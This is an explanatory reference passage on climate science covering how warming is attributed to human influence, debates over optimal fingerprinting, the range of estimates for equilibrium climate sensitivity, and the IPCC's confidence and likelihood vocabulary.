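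If the Sun had caused the warming, the stratosphere, which begins 10 to 15 km up, should have warmed along with the air below it. Near the ground, extra carbon dioxide keeps heat from escaping, but in the thin air of the stratosphere it mainly helps the air radiate heat to space. Since satellite measurements began in 1979, the lower atmosphere has warmed and the stratosphere has cooled.

Ozone loss caused part of the stratospheric cooling. Ozone absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, and CFCs destroyed some of the ozone. This was the main reason the lower stratosphere cooled until the mid-1990s, so cooling there is weak evidence about carbon dioxide. The upper stratosphere provides better evidence. Eyring and colleagues cite a 2016 analysis by Mitchell, which found that human influence cooled it by 2°C to 3°C between 1979 and 2015. Greenhouse gases caused two thirds of that cooling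 and ozone loss caused one third. This is strong evidence about the kind of cause, but it does not show how much the surface should have warmed.

Measurements of the Sun also suggest that people caused the warming. The Sun's output rises and falls over a cycle of about 11 years, but it has shown little long-term change that could explain the warming. Forster and colleagues estimate a solar forcing of 0.01 W/m² between pre-industrial times and the 2009–2019 cycle, with an upper limit of 0.08 W/m². Dividing that upper limit by AR6's feedback parameter of 1.16 gives only 0.07°C of eventual warming. The forcing from all human influences up to 2025 is much larger, at 3.10 W/m².

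The same simple approach gives about the right amount of human-caused warming. AR6's human forcing for 2019 was 2.72 W/m², and its transient climate response is 1.8°C for 3.93 W/m²:

2.72 × 1.8 / 3.93 = 1.25°C

This is warming since 1750, and up to about 0.2°C of it may have happened before the 1850–1900 baseline. The check is not fully independent, because past warming was part of the evidence for the 1.8°C estimate. Eyring and colleagues report that statistical studies relating temperature to forcing without a climate model also match the fingerprint results.

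### From "discernible" to "unequivocal"

In its first report, in 1990, the IPCC said scientists were unlikely to detect the enhanced greenhouse effect unequivocally for a decade or more. Its later reports were progressively firmer in attributing warming to people.

| Report | Conclusion | Main new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on climate | Model runs with aerosols as well as greenhouse gases; early comparisons of observed and simulated patterns |
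| 2001 | Greenhouse gases likely caused most of the warming of the past 50 years | A longer record; better estimates of natural variability; regressions that separated several causes |
| 2007 | The same, but very likely | More models; signs of human influence in the ocean and on every continent except Antarctica |
| 2013 | Human influence was extremely likely the dominant cause of warming since the mid-20th century | A new generation of models; human influence in more parts of the climate system |
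| 2021 | Human influence has unequivocally warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land | Further warming; revised temperature records; methods that allow for more sources of error |

Allen and Tett contributed to the evidence behind the 2001 statement. They detected the effect of greenhouse gases with high confidence in the pattern of temperature at different heights, but the combined signal of sulphate aerosols and ozone loss was less clear.

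Between the 2013 and 2021 reports, the world warmed by about another 0.2°C, and better data and methods added about 0.1°C to the estimate of past warming. The slow warming after 1998, which had counted against the models in 2013, also ended. The 2021 report could therefore estimate how much of the warming since 1850–1900 people caused, whereas the 2013 report's estimate started from 1951.

The last step in the table looks larger than it was because the claim changed along with the certainty. The 2013 sentence was about whether people had caused more than half of the warming, while the 2021 sentence, in the *Summary for Policymakers* by Allan, Arias and colleagues, was about whether they had caused any. The *Summary for Policymakers* states as fact, without a probability, that they had. The better comparison with 2013 is AR6's range of 0.8°C to 1.3°C of human-caused warming, whose lower end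 is about three quarters of the observed warming.

Li and Li repeated the attribution for the period up to each IPCC report, using today's models and temperature records. With data up to 1990, the widely used version of the regression did not detect human influence, but their new version did. Both versions detected it with data up to the second report. These results make the first report's caution in 1990 and the second report's mild claim in 1995 look reasonable, although scientists at the time had poorer models and data.

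### Natural fluctuations that models may miss

If simulated climates fluctuate less than the real climate, the confidence intervals are too narrow, and researchers may detect a human influence that is not there. Allen and Tett warned of this, particularly for small regions. The problem is hard to rule out because thermometer records are short and include human-caused warming.

Records from tree rings, corals and sediments give a longer view. Several studies found that models match past fluctuations over a few decades, but Laepple and Huybers reported in 2014 that, over centuries, the variance of ocean temperature was at least ten times larger in the records than in the models. Ten times the variance means fluctuations about 3.2 times as large, which would very roughly widen AR6's ±0.2°C for internal variability to ±0.6°C. The range for human-caused warming would then be much wider, but natural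 fluctuations would still be too small to explain the whole degree of warming.

Other evidence suggests that the models fluctuate too much. Li and Li found more variability in the models than in the observations in most regions, though 70 years of data is too short a record to test fluctuations that last for centuries. In the five most variable CMIP6 models, natural swings approach half the size of the observed warming. Even in those models, the swings have a different geographical pattern from human-caused warming.

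The ocean has absorbed most of the Earth's energy surplus, which averaged 1.04 W/m² from 2006 to 2025. If heat coming out of the ocean had warmed the surface, the ocean would have cooled. A natural change in clouds could in principle warm both the air and the ocean, but it would have to last for decades and would not explain why the upper stratosphere cooled.

### The trade-off between greenhouse gases and aerosols

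Uncertainty about aerosols affects the separate contributions much more than the total. Ribes and colleagues estimated the following for 2020:

| Cause | Effect on temperature |
|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases | +1.54 ± 0.33°C |
| Other human influences, mainly aerosols | –0.39 ± 0.28°C |
| All human influences | +1.15 ± 0.15°C |

The total warming people caused is more certain than either of its parts, the warming from greenhouse gases and the cooling from aerosols. If the errors in the two parts were independent, the uncertainty in the total would be about 0.43°C. It is much smaller because the temperature record constrains their sum. If aerosols cooled the world more than expected, greenhouse gases must have warmed it more to produce the observed warming.

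The regression often fails to separate greenhouse warming from aerosol cooling, because the cooling looks roughly like the warming in reverse. AR6's ranges are therefore wide, at 1.0°C to 2.0°C of warming from greenhouse gases and 0.0°C to 0.8°C of cooling from other human influences. This uncertainty matters more for projecting future warming than for deciding who caused past warming, because if aerosol cooling is strong, temperatures will rise more as the air gets cleaner.

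### Statisticians' criticism of the regression

Ross McKitrick, who also criticised the tests of old projections, has made the broadest attack on the method. In *The IPCC’s attribution methodology is fundamentally flawed* (2021), he calls the method's results "unreliable and largely meaningless" and argues that Allen and Tett misstated the theorem that is supposed to guarantee unbiased and precise estimates. The theorem requires, among other things, that whatever the fingerprints leave unexplained be unrelated to them. If researchers omit a natural cause whose pattern resembles the human one, the regression will attribute its effect to people.

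The main reply to this criticism is that the estimates remain unbiased under ordinary conditions, provided the control runs are independent of the observations. If those runs misrepresent real variability, the method can no longer be assumed to be the most precise available, but that alone doesn't make the scaling factors wrong. This answers only part of the criticism, because the analysis could still be missing a cause. No regression can rule that out by itself, so physical evidence from the Sun, the stratosphere and the ocean is more useful for that purpose.

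The residual consistency test is also weaker than its name suggests. *Bayesian Quantification of Covariance Matrix Estimation Uncertainty in Optimal Fingerprinting* (2022) notes that the test assumes the estimate of variability is accurate, so a pass means only that the data did not contradict that assumption. In *Assessing the robustness of zonal mean climate change detection* (2002), Thorne, Jones, Allen, Tett and colleagues found that detection depended on how they prepared the data and which algorithm they used, and in some cases they detected nothing.

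Li and Li use recent data to show how much these choices matter. They compared three versions of the regression in eight overlapping regions, from the whole world down to parts of North America. They detected human influence with every version in every region, but the estimated size of the effect was less stable. Their preferred version put the global scaling factor above one, meaning that the models had simulated too little human-caused warming since 1951. This is surprising because the CMIP6 average has warmed too fast since 1970. Part of the reason may be that the models simulated too much aerosol cooling before about 2000. The variation that the regression left unexplained also failed the consistency test for the whole world, so the exact global figure is unreliable.

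The results for natural causes were worse. In Eurasia the scaling factor was below zero, which, taken literally, would mean volcanic eruptions warm the continent.

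## Combining separate lines of evidence into one range

Scientists estimate equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) in several ways and combine the results. The temperature record alone is not enough because aerosols have offset an uncertain share of the greenhouse warming.

### Forty years at 1.5°C to 4.5°C

In 1979 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, chaired by the meteorologist Jule Charney, estimated that ECS was between 1.5°C and 4.5°C, most likely near 3°C. The committee relied largely on the first two global climate models, which, according to Skeptical Science, gave 2°C and 4°C. According to *Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?* (Sherwood and Forest, 2024), the committee also examined how processes missing from the models might change the answer. It kept the models' average as its best guess and set a wide range around it.

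The IPCC's fourth assessment raised the lower end of the range to 2°C in 2007. Estimates from the temperature record then came out low, including one of 2.0°C by Otto and colleagues, and in 2013 the fifth assessment returned to the earlier range, which it called "likely".

One reason for the lack of progress was that models' estimates of ECS did not converge. They differ mostly because of low clouds, and the IPCC notes that the spread was larger in CMIP6 than in CMIP5. Sherwood and Forest add that IPCC authors review research but are not allowed to do any, which limited their ability to combine conflicting estimates statistically.

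Scientists made some progress even though the range stayed the same. The climate scientist Andrew Dessler, quoted by Skeptical Science, considers Charney's estimate of the uncertainty "way, way too small" for what scientists knew in 1979. If he is right, later research supplied much of the evidence that the committee lacked when it published its range.

### The evidence in AR6

The IPCC used four kinds of evidence in AR6:

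| Evidence | Central estimate | Likely | Very likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical processes | 3.4°C | 2.5–5.1°C | 2.1–7.7°C |
| Temperature record since 1850 | 2.5–3.5°C | above 2.2°C | above 1.8°C |
| Past climates | 3.3–3.4°C | below 4.5°C | above 1.5°C |
| Relationships across models | 2.4–3.3°C | not given | 1.5–5.0°C |
| All combined | 3°C | 2.5–4.0°C | 2.0–5.0°C |

A one-sided limit is looser than either end of a two-sided range with the same likelihood label. "Very likely above 1.8°C" allows a 10% chance of a lower value, while a very likely range of 2.0°C to 5.0°C allows about a 5% chance of a value beyond each end.

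The estimate from physical processes is the sum of feedbacks set out at the start of this reference. The total, –1.16 W/m² per °C, has a standard deviation of 0.40. Moving it by that much in each direction gives:

3.93 / 1.56 = 2.5°C and 3.93 / 0.76 = 5.2°C

Process evidence is therefore good at ruling out a low sensitivity and poor at ruling out a high one.

### The temperature record and the pattern of warming

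To estimate ECS from past warming, researchers rearrange the energy equation:

ECS = F₂ₓ × ΔT / (ΔF – ΔN)

Between 1850–1900 and 2006–2019, according to the IPCC, the world warmed by 1.03°C, the forcing rose by 2.20 W/m² and the energy imbalance rose by 0.59 W/m². With 3.93 W/m² for doubled carbon dioxide:

3.93 × 1.03 / (2.20 – 0.59) = 2.5°C

The estimate ranges from 1.6°C to 4.8°C, mainly because the effect of aerosols is uncertain. It is 4.3°C if the forcing rose by only 1.53 W/m², the low end of its range, and 1.7°C if the forcing rose by 2.91 W/m².

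This calculation assumes that future warming will cause the same feedbacks as past warming. That is probably wrong, because feedbacks depend on where the warming happens, which climate scientists call the pattern effect. Air rising from the warm western tropical Pacific carries heat into the upper atmosphere across the tropics. Over the cooler eastern Pacific, this warmer air aloft traps moisture near the surface, which favours low cloud that reflects sunlight. Because the west has so far warmed more than the east, clouds have probably restrained global warming more than they will later.

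Researchers can check the size of the effect in a model, because they know the model's true sensitivity. For the American model GFDL-CM4, the formula gives 1.8°C when they apply it to the simulated historical period, but the model's ECS is 5.0°C. For the British model HadGEM3-GC3.1-LL, the figures are 4.1°C and 5.5°C.

The IPCC corrects for the pattern effect by adding a term, α′, to the feedback parameter:

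ECS = –F₂ₓ / (α + α′)

The historical figures give an α of –1.56. The table shows how much the answer depends on the correction.

| Correction, α′ | ECS |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5°C |
| 0.1 | 2.7°C |
| 0.5 | 3.7°C |
| 1.0 | 7.0°C |

Models that simulate their own ocean suggest a correction of about 0.1, while atmosphere models given the observed sea temperatures suggest about 0.5. With the larger correction, and allowing for the uncertainty in every term, the IPCC gets a median ECS of 3.5°C and a range of 1.7°C to 13.8°C. The lower end has hardly moved from 1.6°C, but the upper end has nearly tripled. AR6 therefore used the temperature record to set a minimum for ECS but not a maximum.

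The correction relies on models to predict how the pattern will change, but most of them fail to reproduce the recent cooling of the eastern Pacific. The IPCC has high confidence that the feedbacks will eventually become less stabilising but low confidence that this will happen before 2100.

### Past climates

Past climates have two advantages over the temperature record. The changes were large, and they lasted long enough for the ocean to settle, so ΔN is close to zero. But researchers have to infer both the temperature and the forcing from indirect evidence.

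For the last ice age, they count the ice sheets as a forcing, because the definition of ECS leaves out the slow response of ice. Suppose that the ice sheets, lower greenhouse gases and other influences reduced the forcing by 7 W/m², a round figure, and that the world was 6°C colder:

3.93 × 6 / 7 = 3.4°C

Published estimates for this period differ a good deal. In 2020, Sherwood and colleagues got 2.6°C and Jessica Tierney and colleagues got 3.8°C. For the warm Pliocene, about 3 million years ago, when carbon dioxide was between 350 and 425 parts per million, the estimates in AR6 are 3.2°C and 3.7°C.

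Studies of the whole series of ice ages and warm intervals have produced much higher values, including one of 10.2°C. The IPCC had low confidence in them, partly because the size of the earlier ice sheets is poorly known and partly because the simple equation leaves out some of the ways that changes in the Earth's orbit affected temperature.

An unknown forcing could also make the better estimates wrong. Sherwood and Forest cite concerns that wildfires before the industrial era may have produced more or less smoke than researchers have assumed.

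### Relationships across models

Some studies find an observable quantity that is correlated with ECS across models, then use its observed value to choose among the models. Climate scientists call such a relationship an emergent constraint. For example, models with a high ECS tend to simulate faster warming since the 1970s. In 2020, Femke Nijsse and colleagues used this relationship and the observed warming to estimate an ECS of 2.6°C, with a range of 1.5°C to 4.0°C. Simulated warming since 1850 shows no such relationship with ECS, partly because many models with a high ECS also have strong aerosol cooling.

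With so many variables to choose from, researchers can find thousands of statistically significant relationships by chance. A relationship is therefore weak evidence unless physics explains it, and even then an error shared by all the models may distort it. AR6 used only relationships that involve global temperature or the global energy budget. It left out those based on tropical low clouds, which mostly gave a climate sensitivity of 3.5°C to 4°C, because using them requires assuming that the models have every other feedback right.

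### How combining estimates narrows the range

Suppose evidence from the ice age gives an ECS of 3.0 ± 1.0°C and evidence from cloud physics gives 3.5 ± 0.8°C. If their errors are independent, the best combination weights each estimate by one over the square of its uncertainty:

(3.0 / 1.0² + 3.5 / 0.8²) / (1 / 1.0² + 1 / 0.8²) = 3.3°C

The uncertainty of the result is:

1 / √(1 / 1.0² + 1 / 0.8²) = 0.6°C

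The combined estimate, 3.3 ± 0.6°C, is more precise than either estimate alone because the two are unlikely to have the same error.

As with an average of related models, the gain from combining the estimates depends on their errors being independent. If both estimates share an error of 0.7°C, perhaps from the same faulty assumption about clouds, the best combination is 3.4 ± 0.8°C. If the shared error is 0.8°C, the ice-age estimate adds nothing to the cloud-physics estimate of 3.5 ± 0.8°C.

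Bayes' rule is a more general way of combining evidence, which also works for lopsided ranges and one-sided limits. A researcher gives each possible ECS a starting probability, called the prior, and multiplies it by the likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if that value were true. Rescaling the products to add up to 100% gives the final probabilities. Here is an invented example with only three possible values:

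| ECS | Likelihood, ice age | Likelihood, temperature record | Result with equal priors | Result with priors of 20%, 30% and 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 0.3 | 0.2 | 12% | 7% |
| 3°C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 69% | 64% |
| 4.5°C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 19% | 29% |

Neither kind of evidence rules out 2°C by itself, but together they make it improbable. The evidence against 4.5°C comes mostly from the ice ages, because the temperature record barely counts against it. The choice of prior matters most at the extremes, where the evidence is weakest.

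### The 2020 assessment

Steven Sherwood and 24 colleagues carried out the full calculation in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (2020). They combined process understanding, the temperature record and past climates, but left out emergent constraints. They estimated effective sensitivity, which is found by extrapolating a 150-year model run to equilibrium and is usually slightly lower than true ECS.

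"An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence" (2020) gave a median climate sensitivity of 3.1°C, with a 66% range of 2.6°C to 3.9°C and a 90% range of 2.3°C to 4.7°C. A value below 2°C was hard to reconcile with any of the three kinds of evidence. The strongest evidence against values above 4.5°C came from the last ice age, which would have been colder if the climate were that sensitive.

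They also repeated the calculation with different assumptions. According to Skeptical Science, the 66% range stayed within 2.3°C to 4.5°C and the 90% range within 2.0°C to 5.7°C. These wider limits are a better guide to what they could rule out. Sherwood and Forest report that switching between two priors that each had supporters could move an end of the range as much as leaving out a line of evidence.

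### How AR6 chose its numbers

AR6's authors followed the same reasoning but set the final range by judgement, to the nearest half degree:

1. They set the bottom of the very likely range at 2°C, which both process understanding and the temperature record supported.
2. They set the top at 5°C, using the emergent constraints. Sherwood's team had reached a similar limit without them.
3. They chose 3°C as the best estimate, since it was close to the central estimates from all four kinds of evidence or at least consistent with them.
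4. They placed the ends of the likely range about halfway between the best estimate and the ends of the very likely range, which gives 2.5°C and 4°C.

The IPCC therefore mostly interpolated the likely range. It was also less confident about the 5°C limit than about the rest of the assessment. It used a similar method for the transient climate response (TCR), reaching a best estimate of 1.8°C and a very likely range of 1.2°C to 2.4°C. That range is narrower partly because the pattern effect influences past warming and TCR in similar ways, so it distorts the estimate less.

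Earlier assessments used the models' own ECS values as evidence, and relied mostly on them until 2001. AR6 stopped using them this way, mainly to avoid counting the same information twice, since models already contribute to all four rows of the table. The models' shared code and tuning were further reasons, and the CMIP6 models that simulated too much warming would have raised the range.

Even without the models' ECS values, the remaining evidence is not independent, because models supply part of the forcing estimates, the correction for the pattern effect and the conversion of local ice-age temperatures into a global average. The IPCC allowed for this by widening some of the separate ranges, and judged it improbable that all the evidence was biased in the same direction. That judgement is reasonable, but nobody can calculate how much the ranges should be widened.

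The agreement between AR6 and the 2020 assessment is not independent confirmation, because AR6 drew on the earlier work and Piers Forster, who helped lead the AR6 chapter, was one of Sherwood's co-authors.

### The case for a lower sensitivity

Nicholas Lewis, the independent researcher who had criticised the carbon-dioxide-only projections of the 1970s, reworked the 2020 assessment in 2022. His median was 2.16°C, with a 66% range of 1.75°C to 2.7°C and a 90% range of 1.55°C to 3.2°C. Lewis (2025) breaks down the difference in *Comment on “Opinion: Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?”*, a reply to Sherwood and Forest:

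| Change, added to those above it | Median |
|---|---|
| Sherwood and colleagues' result | 3.1°C |
| Different prior and corrected likelihoods | 3.23°C |
| Different treatment of the forcing from doubled CO₂ and of the ratio of ECS to effective sensitivity | 2.82°C |
| AR6 figures for past forcing and temperature | 2.64°C |
| Less cooling and more forcing in the ice age | 2.48°C |
| New model results for the Pliocene | 2.36°C |
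| Revised process feedbacks, mainly clouds | 2.19°C |
| Smaller pattern effect and weaker aerosol cooling | 2.16°C |

The largest reduction comes from correcting what Lewis calls an inconsistency. Sherwood's team estimated feedbacks as if from a straight line through a 150-year model run, but took the forcing from a different kind of experiment, which usually gives a higher value for it. Lewis calculates that this made the estimates from two of the three kinds of evidence about 16% too high.

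Sherwood and Forest had dismissed the alleged errors as differences of opinion with little effect. They attributed the low result to selective use of evidence, above all the rejection of a large pattern effect and the reduction in aerosol cooling. The table supports Lewis on this point, because those two changes together lower the median by only 0.03°C. Lewis also denies using the temperature record to rule out a high sensitivity. By itself, that record gave a range of 1.2°C to 7.6°C.

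Sherwood and Forest also make a broader criticism that is harder to answer. They argue that when several methods are defensible, researchers should average over them, because choosing one makes the range too narrow. After the statistical corrections, almost every choice Lewis made lowered the estimate. For example, he assumed the ice age was about 4.5°C colder than pre-industrial times, which is in line with a 2022 reconstruction by James Annan and colleagues but outside AR6's range of 5°C to 7°C. Lewis's work is a good reason to doubt that 2°C is a firm minimum, but his 90% range, which ends at 3.2°C, looks much too narrow.

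### The case for a higher sensitivity

James Hansen and colleagues argued in *Global warming in the pipeline* (2023) that ECS is 4.8 ± 1.2°C. Their main evidence is also the ice age, which they take to have been about 7°C colder. With a forcing of 5.75 W/m², the simple calculation gives their result:

3.93 × 7 / 5.75 = 4.8°C

If the forcing were 7 W/m², the same cooling would give 3.9°C. That forcing with Lewis's 4.5°C of cooling would give 2.5°C. Much of the difference between the lowest and highest estimates therefore comes from disagreement about how cold the ice age was and what made it cold.

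In 2025 Hansen's group gave a narrower estimate of 4.5 ± 0.5°C. It depends on their argument that aerosol cooling is strong, which they support with their high estimate of the forcing from cleaner ship fuel.

There are good reasons to doubt the ±0.5°C. Tierney's team also found a cold ice age, about 6°C below pre-industrial temperatures, but estimated an ECS of only 3.8°C. Strong aerosol cooling also has to fit the timing of past warming, which was the difficulty with the 7°C model in Mauritsen and Roeckner's experiment. CESM2 simulated an ice age that was far too cold, but Sherwood and Forest cite an improved version that simulates past climates well with an ECS of 4°C. None of this excludes 4.5°C, which is inside AR6's very likely range.

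### What the growing energy imbalance adds

The Earth is gaining heat faster than it used to. The IPCC put the average energy imbalance at 0.57 W/m² for 1971–2018 and 0.79 W/m² for 2006–2018, and the 2026 update by Forster, Walsh and colleagues gives 1.04 W/m² for 2006–2025. Satellites track changes in the imbalance well but cannot measure its absolute size accurately enough, so researchers use ocean measurements to set the average level of the satellite record. The adjusted record shows that the imbalance doubled from about 0.5 W/m² in the first decade of this century to about 1.0 W/m² in the decade to 2022.

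Gunnar Myhre and colleagues used this trend to test models in *Science* in 2025. Between 2001 and 2023, the Earth absorbed increasing amounts of sunlight and sent more heat to space, but the increase in absorbed sunlight was larger. Models with an ECS below 2.5°C failed to reproduce these two trends. This counts against Lewis's median, though only a few models have an ECS that low, and some of them are closely related.

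The satellite trend is weaker evidence for a particular high value of ECS. In the historical formula, raising the imbalance by 0.25 W/m² raises ECS from 2.5°C to 3.0°C, but an equal increase in the forcing cancels the effect, and the forcing is uncertain by about ±0.7 W/m². Sherwood and Forest therefore expect little benefit from measuring the present imbalance more precisely. In their view, scientists already know the imbalance well but do not know how to infer ECS from it.

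The rise since 2015 has also been about twice as large as in the CMIP6 models that Watson-Parris and colleagues tested in 2026, including very sensitive ones, so high sensitivity alone does not seem to explain it. What the rise means for estimates of sensitivity depends largely on why the Earth has become less reflective. If clouds are thinning because the world is warmer, the cloud feedback is probably stronger than AR6 estimated. If cleaner air is the main cause, aerosols had probably been hiding more warming than AR6 assumed, which would also raise the estimate from the temperature record. If the cause is a natural fluctuation, the imbalance should fall back and the estimate of ECS need not change. *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity* (Marvel and Webb, 2025) still describes the range of sensitivity as large, despite advances in combining evidence.

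## Grading a finding

After combining the evidence on a question, the IPCC uses a fixed vocabulary to tell readers how far to trust the answer. AR6 states that equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) is "very likely" between 2°C and 5°C, which means a probability of at least 90%. It also attaches "high confidence" to the lower limit and "medium confidence" to the upper one, but these confidence terms are not defined by probabilities.

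The four-page *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the rules for grading a finding. AR6 used the same process, shown as a diagram in its *Box 1.1, Figure 1*.

### Evidence and agreement

An author team first rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. Evidence is generally most robust when several independent kinds of good evidence support the same conclusion. If thirty related climate models give the same result but nothing outside the models supports it, the evidence may still be only limited or medium.

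The team then rates agreement among the scientists who study the question, not among its own members, as low, medium or high. Agreement also differs from consistency, because ten small studies with the same flaw can all give the same result without convincing the rest of the field.

The two ratings determine what the team does next:

| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
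| **High agreement** | Confidence or probability, if possible | Confidence or probability, if possible | Confidence or probability |
| **Medium agreement** | No rule | No rule | Confidence or probability, if possible |
| **Low agreement** | Ratings only | No rule | Confidence or probability, if possible |

A team that cannot go beyond the two ratings publishes them as they are, for example "robust evidence, medium agreement". The guidance does not cover the three cells marked "no rule", so teams have to use their own judgement there.

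### Confidence

Confidence has five levels, from very low to very high, and combines the ratings for evidence and agreement into one judgement about whether a finding is valid. It rises with both, but no formula sets the level, and two teams could reasonably give different levels to the same combination. Mastrandrea and colleagues ask authors to use "low" and "very low" only for matters of major concern and to explain why they are presenting such a finding.

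*Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments* (Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2019) quotes typical examples from the fifth assessment (AR5). Confidence in estimates of how rainfall over land had changed was low for the years before 1951, because the data were too sparse, and medium after that. Confidence was also low in projections of tropical cyclones for individual ocean basins, since there were few studies, the studies disagreed and natural variability was large. Low confidence here means that scientists know too little to say much about a change in cyclones, not that a change is unlikely.

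Confidence is different from probability. Someone tossing an ordinary coin can put the chance of heads at 50% with very high confidence. A doctor might also give an untested drug a 50% chance of working, but with very low confidence. One good trial could change the doctor's estimate a great deal, while more tosses would hardly change the estimate for the coin.

Many statisticians would object that a probability is a degree of belief, so a team could put a number on its confidence. The IPCC used to do this. Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote its first common guidance in 2000, for the third assessment, and defined each level of confidence as a range of probabilities. The guidance for the fourth assessment (AR4) changed the numbers, and the 2010 note removed them.

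| Confidence | Moss and Schneider, 2000 | AR4 guidance, 2005 | Since 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 95% or more | At least 9 in 10 | No number |
| High | 67–95% | About 8 in 10 | No number |
| Medium | 33–67% | About 5 in 10 | No number |
| Low | 5–33% | About 2 in 10 | No number |
| Very low | 5% or less | Less than 1 in 10 | No number |

In AR4, "medium confidence" meant that a statement was about as likely to be false as true, which makes it strange to report such a statement as a finding. A bigger problem was that AR4 also had a separate likelihood scale, so authors had two sets of words for probabilities and sometimes used them interchangeably. Working Group II's summary called it "likely" that human-caused warming had discernibly affected many physical and biological systems, then stated almost the same claim with "high confidence".

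### Likelihood

A team that has enough confidence in a finding and can put a probability on it may use the likelihood scale. Mastrandrea and colleagues list seven terms and allow three more from AR4, marked here with an asterisk.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely* | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not* | More than 50%, up to 100% |
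| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely* | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges are nested, so an outcome with a 97% probability is likely, very likely and extremely likely at once. "Likely" means 66% to 100%, not 66% to 90%. The boundaries are also deliberately fuzzy, so that authors need not argue over whether a probability is 89% or 91%. Mastrandrea and colleagues would rather authors with enough information gave numbers instead of these terms.

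"About as likely as not" is only for outcomes with a known probability near one half. A team that doesn't know the probability should report its ratings of evidence and agreement instead.

A likelihood term that applies to each of several findings may not apply to them in combination. If two independent findings are each "likely", the chance that both are true may be as low as 0.66 × 0.66, or 44%. For a similar reason, Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest grading a cause and its effect separately. Suppose an ice sheet has a 5% chance of collapsing this century and a collapse would almost certainly flood a particular city. The chance of a flood from this cause is about 5%, but reporting only that figure would hide that scientists are almost certain a collapse would flood the city.

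### The six cases

The choice of scale depends on how much scientists know about a quantity. Mastrandrea and colleagues distinguish six cases, labelled A to F. The examples in the table are invented and concern future rainfall in one region.

| Case | What scientists know | Example | What the authors report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The quantity is ambiguous or poorly understood | Rainfall could rise or fall | Evidence and agreement only |
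| B | The direction of change | Rainfall will rise | Confidence, if possible |
| C | The order of magnitude | It will rise by tens of millimetres a year, not hundreds | Confidence, if possible |
| D | A range | It will rise by 20 to 60 mm | Likelihood of the range, if possible; otherwise confidence |
| E | The probability of an outcome or range | There is a 92% chance of a rise above 20 mm | Likelihood |
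| F | A full probability distribution | The chance of every possible change | The distribution, or points along it |

In cases E and F, the team should already have high or very high confidence and may omit the confidence level. "Very likely" with no stated confidence level therefore normally implies at least high confidence in the underlying evidence. The team should also state its assumptions in cases C to F and, in cases D to F, estimate the role of structural uncertainty, which Mastrandrea and colleagues warn experts tend to underestimate.

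### Making the judgement as a team

These steps rely on judgement, so readers need a way to check them. For each key finding, the team writes a traceable account, a passage in the chapter that describes the evidence, how far scientists agree and how the team chose the grade. It may also explain how the team reconciled conflicting evidence and what it assumed. The section numbers in an IPCC summary refer readers to these passages, so someone who thinks the team relied too much on a weak study can dispute the grade.

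Groups tend to converge on one view and become too sure of it, and they can stay too close to an earlier estimate. This may be partly why the 1.5°C to 4.5°C range for ECS lasted so long, although conflicting evidence also helped to keep it in place. To reduce the problem, Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that each author write down a private estimate before the discussion. Suppose five authors put the chance of an ECS above 5°C at 2%, 3%, 5%, 10% and 20%. If a senior colleague opens the meeting by proposing 3%, the last two may settle for 5%, and without written estimates the team will have no record that two members thought the risk was at least twice as high. Private estimates are only a suggestion, as are formal methods for questioning experts.

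People react worse to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of surviving, so authors can state a probability both ways. They should also describe unlikely outcomes that would do great damage, because someone managing a risk may care more about those than about the best estimate.

Authors may state a finding as a fact, with no grade, when the evidence and understanding are overwhelming. AR6, for example, states as a fact that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. Mastrandrea and colleagues give no test for "overwhelming", so the boundary with "virtually certain" is a matter of judgement. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book on the IPCC edited by Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme, describes an exchange about this boundary in 2021, when governments were approving AR6's summary of the physical science. The German delegation asked why it was only virtually certain that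 land would continue to warm more than the ocean surface. AR6's authors replied that they couldn't call it a fact because natural fluctuations could temporarily hide the difference in the near term or at low levels of warming.

### Grading climate sensitivity

The ECS range in AR6 shows how the steps fit together. AR6 used several partly independent kinds of evidence, as the guidance asks. It gave a range based on both calculation and judgement, which puts the finding in case D, and graded that range by its likelihood.

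The evidence for the 5°C limit was weaker than the evidence for the 2°C limit because it depended more on relationships found across climate models. In the final wording, the authors therefore gave 2°C high confidence and 5°C medium confidence. They could have left the confidence levels out if both limits had been rated high confidence. They gave high confidence to the narrower "likely" range of 2.5°C to 4°C.

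"Medium confidence" means that the estimated probability of a value above 5°C could be wrong, but it does not indicate by how much. If the chance of a value below 2°C were 5%, as a 90% range normally implies, but the chance of a value above 5°C were 10%, the range would cover 85% of the probability and would be only "likely".

The upper limit on climate sensitivity has become more precise over three reports. AR4 stated that values substantially above 4.5°C could not be excluded, but gave no probability. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues quote AR5 as calling values above 6°C very unlikely, with medium confidence. AR6 lowered the upper limit, also with medium confidence.

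AR6 handled a similar doubt differently for human-caused warming, by lowering the likelihood term from "very likely" to "likely". For ECS, it kept the stronger likelihood term and expressed the doubt as medium confidence. Both choices are defensible, but a reader comparing the two findings has to know that the doubt is in the likelihood term for warming and in the confidence level for ECS.

### Uneven use across the working groups

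The three working groups have never used the scales in the same way. In the third assessment, Working Group II followed Moss and Schneider, Working Group I devised its own likelihood scale, and Working Group III did not grade its findings. In the fourth, Working Group I mostly used likelihood, Working Group II mostly used confidence, and Working Group III used only evidence and agreement. *Uncertainty* reports that an independent review of the IPCC in 2010 recommended that all three groups adopt Working Group III's approach. The 2010 note instead made evidence and agreement the basis for confidence, and confidence the basis for likelihood.

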